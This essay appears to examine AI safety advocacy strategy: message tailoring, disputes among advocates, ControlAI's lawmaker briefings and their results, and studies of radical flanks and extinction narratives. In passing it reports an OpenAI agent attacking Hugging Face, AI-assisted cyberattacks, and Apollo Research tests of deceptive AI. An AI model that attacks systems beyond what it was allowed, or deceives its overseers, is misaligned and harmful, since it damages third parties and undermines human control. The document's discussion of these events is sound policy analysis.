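A nurse and a senator might need to hear about AI in different ways and from different people, even if nobody confused moderates with radicals. In a 2026 EA Forum post, a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work proposed that AI safety should copy Climate Outreach, a British charity. Climate Outreach sorted the public into seven groups by their values instead of by age or income. It studied what moved each group and whom they trusted, then gave away the results along with training. The original study covered 10,385 people.

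The proposal was to ask the same seven groups about AI, and to use an existing survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes for general attitudes. The specialist thought the most neglected work in AI safety was training messengers whom sceptical adults already trust, such as doctors and religious leaders. Based on an earlier message test, the specialist predicted that messages about present-day harms would do better than existing AI safety messages in most groups, but expected only modest changes in opinion. Readers asked whether the general public was the right audience, and one suggested starting with policy professionals.

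A commenter who briefs ministerial advisers and senior officials in Europe thought the choice of framing was secondary. By his estimate, about 2% of the policymakers he deals with know enough about AI risk to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss the danger, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it. These figures are one person's impressions, but if they are roughly right, the movement needs many more messengers, and few of their listeners will have heard a conflicting message from another advocate.

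More varied messengers would also bring in people whose main concern isn't extinction. Elmore argued that a pause would limit job losses and misinformation as well as the risk of extinction, so people worried about any of these could support it. She also thought a diverse coalition would be harder for one political party to claim. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI" and turn his opponents against the idea overnight.

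Tailoring a message misleads people when an advocate lets them mistake the chosen topic for the advocate's main worry. An advocate can honestly talk to nurses about AI in hospitals, but not if the nurses leave believing that this is what the advocate fears most. Bensinger accuses Amodei of something similar. Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and that it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks as practice. Bensinger objected that someone who expects very powerful AI as soon as Amodei does should not call its dangers distant.

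Davidmanheim would allow an alliance with artists' unions or taxi drivers, as long as everyone in it knows the others have different motives. Simple language does not have to mislead. A commenter gave the example of "grown not crafted", which Soares and Yudkowsky's book uses to describe how companies make AI. The phrase is easier to follow than a technical explanation and no less true.

Alexander wants advocates to vary their plans as well as their messages. He thinks every option is bad and unlikely to work, so he favours "a portfolio of all the different desperate hard strategies" in the hope that one succeeds. On this view, advocates shouldn't want to agree on a single plan while they are so uncertain, because they might all be wrong. A commenter who used to think the same objected that one strategy can harm another. For example, if researchers solve the obvious safety problems, companies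 may release an AI that has less obvious ones. Another participant doubted that companies would hold back a release for most unsolved problems anyway. Messages can also interfere with one another, as when a request for annual reports makes a legislator doubt the person who asks for a halt.

### Nobody can steer the window

Bensinger and Alexander had clashed in spring 2026, after someone asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done wrong about AI risk. Among other things, Bensinger blamed "a culture of caginess, soft-pedaling", in which people tried to sound reassuringly ordinary. He thought they had repeatedly misjudged what the public would accept, and that a society can't make sense of a danger if its specialists don't regularly blurt out what they think.

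Alexander answered that this wasn't true. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had written on his blog that the chance of doom was 50%, and had said that the world would probably pause if everyone thought as he did. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". They didn't say that every strategy except a pause was hopeless because they didn't believe it. Alexander accused MIRI and some PauseAI people of trying to sabotage everyone else's strategy, and feared that they would use any support he gave them for "knifing other safety advocates".

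Bensinger replied that nobody outside the field knows what "really, really badly" means, and that Amodei gave the number only because an interviewer asked. He proposed judging a company by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible the company tries to make each one, though nobody in the exchange did this. His test is better than trading quotations, because a determined reader can find an alarming quotation from almost anyone in the field.

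Shlegeris criticised both Bensinger and Alexander. He thought Bensinger had described parts of the Anthropic leadership's outlook reasonably well but had badly misunderstood the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, who had never pressed Shlegeris to play down his concerns. He also thought MIRI's people attacked other advocates because they sincerely disagreed with them, not as a strategy. Bensinger apologised for blurring the groups together, and Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI was deliberately undermining effective altruists. Another participant remained angry and believed Open Philanthropy had cut off funding largely to punish people who didn't communicate as its main donor wanted, which would amount to using money to enforce message discipline. Others disputed parts of this account.

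Davidmanheim built on Bensinger's complaint but set aside honesty and asked whether strategic speech works. To shift the Overton window on purpose, an advocate has to predict how listeners will react, how other people will react to them, and what journalists and opponents will do with the words. All these people are also trying to influence one another. Advocates overrate their chances because they remember the campaigns that succeeded, and nobody writes up the clever phrases that had no effect.

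The essay's main example is effective altruism. For years, many in the movement said "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, as Davidmanheim admits doing, and waited for a better time to be blunt. Then AI improved and the public suddenly became interested. Prominent outsiders began talking about extinction without any careful preparation, while the movement's public position was milder than what many of its members believed. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, described a similar shock that July, when the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to have "blown the Overton Window right open". Leong warned that the window might not stay open, since it hadn't after ChatGPT launched.

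These cases show that events can matter more than messages, though the messages may still have had an effect. Davidmanheim thinks most of the movement's patient work on its credibility seems to have helped, and admits that Bensinger's story is the kind of tidy after-the-fact explanation the essay warns against.

If advocates can't predict these effects, they have no good reason to understate or overstate what they believe. The EA Forum user who wanted everyone to call AI terrifying now and restore the caveats later was relying on such a forecast, as is the policy adviser who keeps quiet about extinction. The same uncertainty is a reason not to police how allies speak. Davidmanheim writes that an uncertain theory of the window "certainly doesn't license you to censure others for how they speak". That applies both to moderates who want radicals to tone it down and to radicals who think a moderate's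 choice of words is helping to doom everyone, though each can still say that the other is wrong about AI.

Davidmanheim makes an exception for situations with a well-defined audience and quick feedback. Shlegeris's meetings with company staff fit that description, and so do negotiations over the clauses of a bill like SB 1047. A commenter recalled an effective altruist's advice to stay away from an event with British policymakers because the commenter's views sounded "a little too crazy", and Davidmanheim didn't think the advice was obviously wrong. He thinks an advocate who won't discuss something should say so openly rather than offer a milder opinion. Leahy and Alfour would probably not accept that, because openly declining to discuss a halt would still hide how many people want one.

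## What the evidence shows about lawmakers and the public

### Does talk of extinction put lawmakers off?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks the group has already answered this question. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* divides the strategy into two steps: design policies that would prevent superintelligence, then inform everyone with a part in democratic decisions and convince them to take a stance. In a LessWrong post in February 2026, Alfour recalled that many policy experts had told ControlAI it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some had recommended talking about "current issues" instead. By the time he wrote the post, the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and 112 had backed its campaign.

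Alfour's explanation is that most lawmakers have never heard of the danger. He thinks getting their attention is hard and informing them takes time, but persuading them is the easiest part because they already care about staying alive. He blamed the AI safety community's reluctance to try this on what he called "The Spectre", a shared habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk of extinction, such as taking a safety job at an AI company or funding a think tank that avoids the subject. He admitted that ControlAI had once done something similar by running short campaigns on topics including deepfakes. On LessWrong, habryka called the deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour rejected the charge.

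The most detailed figures come from an EA Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on UK lawmakers. By 5 May 2026, it had gained 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians it met who hadn't already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. In July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

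Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism. They compared the campaign with eight others:

| Campaign | Support gained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years |
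| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | about 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 signatories | about 3 years |
| PSC pledge on Palestine | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote | 223,737 pledges from voters | about 12 months |
| Results UK | more than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years |
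| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 signatures on a Commons motion | 3.5 years |

ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly twice Zero Hour's rate. Its rate looks less unusual when only MPs are counted. It recruited about 46 MPs in sixteen months, or 35 a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in one year. The Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for three people sending cold emails. But the Big Ask, with a staff of at least 120, won the support of 64% of MPs and got a climate law.

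In February, a critic on LessWrong had questioned the scale of this support. The critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, out of 650 in the Commons, and pointed to a recent motion about AI that 33 MPs had signed without any such campaign. The critic also looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate impact of data centres. Alfour answered that the briefings had also led to two debates in the House of Lords. The critic replied that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

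A sample of five can't show much, and Lake has since become more active. According to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), he secured the first debate on that subject in the Commons chamber, scheduled for 19 November 2026. But the critic wanted to see many lawmakers treat an AI takeover as one of their main issues, and one MP's progress doesn't meet that standard.

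### What the lawmakers signed

The campaign statement is milder than Alfour's account of it might suggest. Its signatories say bluntly that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", but they mention extinction only as a warning from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. They then ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could sign the statement without supporting a halt.

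ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence in its published plan, but in its UK statement it asked only for an incremental step. The sign-up rate suggests that lawmakers can hear about extinction and still agree to a moderate request. It doesn't show whether the experts were right to worry about proposing a halt.

The briefings also relied on the authority of people who don't share ControlAI's aims. In *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* (leticiagarcia, 2025), a ControlAI policy adviser explains that an advocate who simply says "AI poses an extinction risk" has to prove it. The adviser instead showed parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories. The adviser also used experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Alfour's critic pointed out that Lake drew on Apollo's work in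 his speech too. Campaigners would have had less to show people if all safety researchers had become campaigners.

ControlAI made a larger request in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the group that would ban superintelligence, with possible prison sentences for violations. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said it didn't support the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

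Seventy is about three quarters of the 93 Westminster supporters that ControlAI had in May. It is unclear how many names appear on both lists, but the larger request plainly didn't deter most of the people one would expect to back it. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who had signed the milder statement, now argues for a prohibition and thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on one (Browne, 2026). In Canada, ControlAI included a prohibition in the statement itself. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists among the statement's backers four Conservative MPs, seven senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's MPs.

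American politicians have made similar proposals. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until there are federal safeguards, and *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would add criminal penalties. Neither bill has the support of the party that controls Congress.

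The effect of advocacy is hard to separate from that of events. The British letter came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* ties the new interest in Washington to such incidents, and describes Senator Josh Hawley sending OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. ControlAI had already signed up most of its UK supporters by then, so the incidents can't explain the first 125, though they may well explain why dozens of lawmakers were ready to go further in September.

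ControlAI also had no comparison group. Every lawmaker it met heard roughly the same pitch, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a milder one. The conversion rate leaves out lawmakers who never answered an email, and they may include those most likely to find the subject absurd. The ControlAI adviser warns that lawmakers won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, which is why the group counts public signatures instead of compliments. ControlAI could test whether the message matters by briefing half of its next hundred lawmakers on extinction and the other half on cyberattacks, then making the same request of both groups.

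### Do mixed requests confuse legislators?

Soares thinks that requests for safety reports lead legislators to underestimate the problem. The people who have written about meeting legislators report instead that legislators are confused about what they are supposed to do.

In May and June 2023 Orpheus, an employee of the Center for AI Safety, had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an interview by Orpheus and hath, records that Orpheus had expected the staff to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction. But most had no strong opinion and were glad to find someone who would answer basic questions. Some were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs" but rarely planned to do anything about them. Many asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus hadn't brought. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or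 playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted only about four staff members who both cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill forward.

Orpheus usually listed loss of control among other dangers in these meetings, so they did not test the bluntest message. Orpheus later wished to have emphasised it more. One fairly prominent person in AI governance had asked Orpheus not to go. Afterwards, Orpheus thought the culture of AI policy discouraged directness too much, but accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct.

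Two years later, replying to the ControlAI adviser's post, Orpheus reported meeting more policymakers who understood the problem at least a little but were "more confused" about solutions. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, is a good example. According to lgonza and the co-author, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began its campaign. Yet in 2024 he told Politico that being scared of advanced models wasn't enough for him to legislate, and that he wanted someone to tell him which specific danger a law would prevent. An EA Forum user excerpted the Politico article under the title *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The article also reports that the Republican chair of the House AI task force talked with IBM and its allies for months and then said more lawmakers were questioning whether the models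 were so dangerous.

Lieu's answer complicates both sides' arguments. He had heard about the extinction risk and signed the 2023 statement, so the problem wasn't that advocates had hidden the risk. But the statement was vague and hadn't given him a mechanism to worry about or a law to pass. Orpheus concluded that advocates should explain specific threats and bring specific proposals, and wanted more coordination around particular policies. Orpheus also warned that bad coordination can lead to inaction because everyone is waiting for a consensus.

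All of this evidence is anecdotal, drawn from a few advocates' recollections and one politician's remarks. No legislator in these accounts complains that two safety groups asked for different things.

ControlAI's supporters provide slight evidence against the idea that modest requests get in the way of large ones. In March 2026, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence, Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as a "last resort" power. John McDonnell, a veteran Labour MP, signed the original statement, co-sponsored the amendment and later signed the letter supporting the ban. The smaller requests don't seem to have convinced him that the problem was small. But ControlAI had presented the danger as superintelligence each time, so his case is weak evidence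 about what happens when advocates request a modest measure without saying what they fear.

Legislators who sign the same statement may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the UK campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. That investment would alarm some supporters of a halt. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members anxious about AI brought up pornographic images, chatbots handling government data, and military systems that might refuse an order to kill. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes the mood as "angst". If advocates all repeated one sentence about AI being dangerous, these members could each agree with it for a different reason.

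### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Holly Elmore expects radicals to make moderates look reasonable, while people who cite "Defund the Police" expect radicals to discredit the whole movement. Social scientists have directly tested how radicals affect the way people see moderates, but in movements other than AI safety.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants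 identified with it more.

The researchers also tested radical tactics and radical aims separately, and only the tactics produced the effect. This matters for AI because the debate is mostly about aims. Soares and Yudkowsky have a radical aim, an international halt, but they pursue it by writing a book and briefing Congress. The experiments give moderates little reason to expect a benefit from such advocates. They don't support the fear of guilt by association either, since the researchers found no sign that a radical agenda hurt moderates.

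In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, and to support it more. Because the researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protest, some other cause, such as closer attention to climate news, might have increased both awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth. The two groups also differed far more in tactics than in goals, since both opposed new oil and gas projects.

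Both studies measured what members of the public thought of a moderate group. A senator's aide may react differently, particularly if a lobbyist tells the aide that moderates and radicals are the same. Participants in the experiments could easily tell the groups apart, but opponents of the police campaign worked hard to keep voters from distinguishing moderates from radicals.

There is no way to tell how much campaigners for a ban helped moderate positions on AI gain ground in British politics in late 2026, because other events also influenced the government. In September it rejected a ban. On 30 November, Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. The demand for a ban may have made these moderate positions easier to adopt, but Burnham gave other reasons. In the transcript published in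 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders and talks with the AI labs, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He also said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Do different audiences need different messages?

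The ControlAI adviser expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different approaches but found that they mostly didn't. ControlAI described the problem to both in the same way and made the same request. A parliamentarian's background, such as technical training or experience of writing regulation, mattered more than party. ControlAI's main adjustment was to tell Labour members about their own government's promise to regulate.

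The advocates did adapt their vocabulary, and lawmakers adapted it further. The three examples here keep the same diagnosis but change the reasons for caring about it. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the European Union. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer worried about superintelligence began by telling the government they were "no Luddite" and praising AI's economic benefits. Orpheus has since advised anyone addressing American officials to explain how an agreement would serve American interests, because appeals to humanity as a whole do little to persuade people whose job is to protect one country.

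There is better evidence on whether extinction warnings distract the general public from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics say they do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

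This gives some support to advocates who want to start with jobs or misinformation, since more of the audience already cares about those. It also removes one reason for keeping quiet about extinction. But reading a headline in a survey isn't much like hearing from a trusted doctor or priest, so the experiments don't test the idea of training messengers for different groups. They also don't measure whether anyone later contacted a politician.

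Advocates may have less control over the public message than either side assumes. An influencer programme called Plz Don't Kill Us recruited dozens of online creators, most of them without much background in AI. It gave them very little guidance and didn't require them to post about AI. According to an EA Forum commenter's summary of reporting by the journalist Celia Ford, the creators still converged on the idea that AI will kill us, and some made protest posters reading "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". The programme's name may have encouraged this. Still, it shows that a movement can end up with one message without anybody enforcing it, even after recruiting a wider range of people to speak for it.

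The organisers measured their success in views per dollar. The commenter complained that this was no better than AI in Context, a more polished video channel that gets millions of views and steers its audience towards a newsletter, because neither was designed to end in a political request. ControlAI does ask its audience to act, and Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 160,000 messages from constituents to US and UK lawmakers. Such messages have produced few signatures so far. lgonza and the co-author estimate that over 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers brought in between five and ten of the 125 parliamentarians who signed, while most of the others signed after someone met with them.
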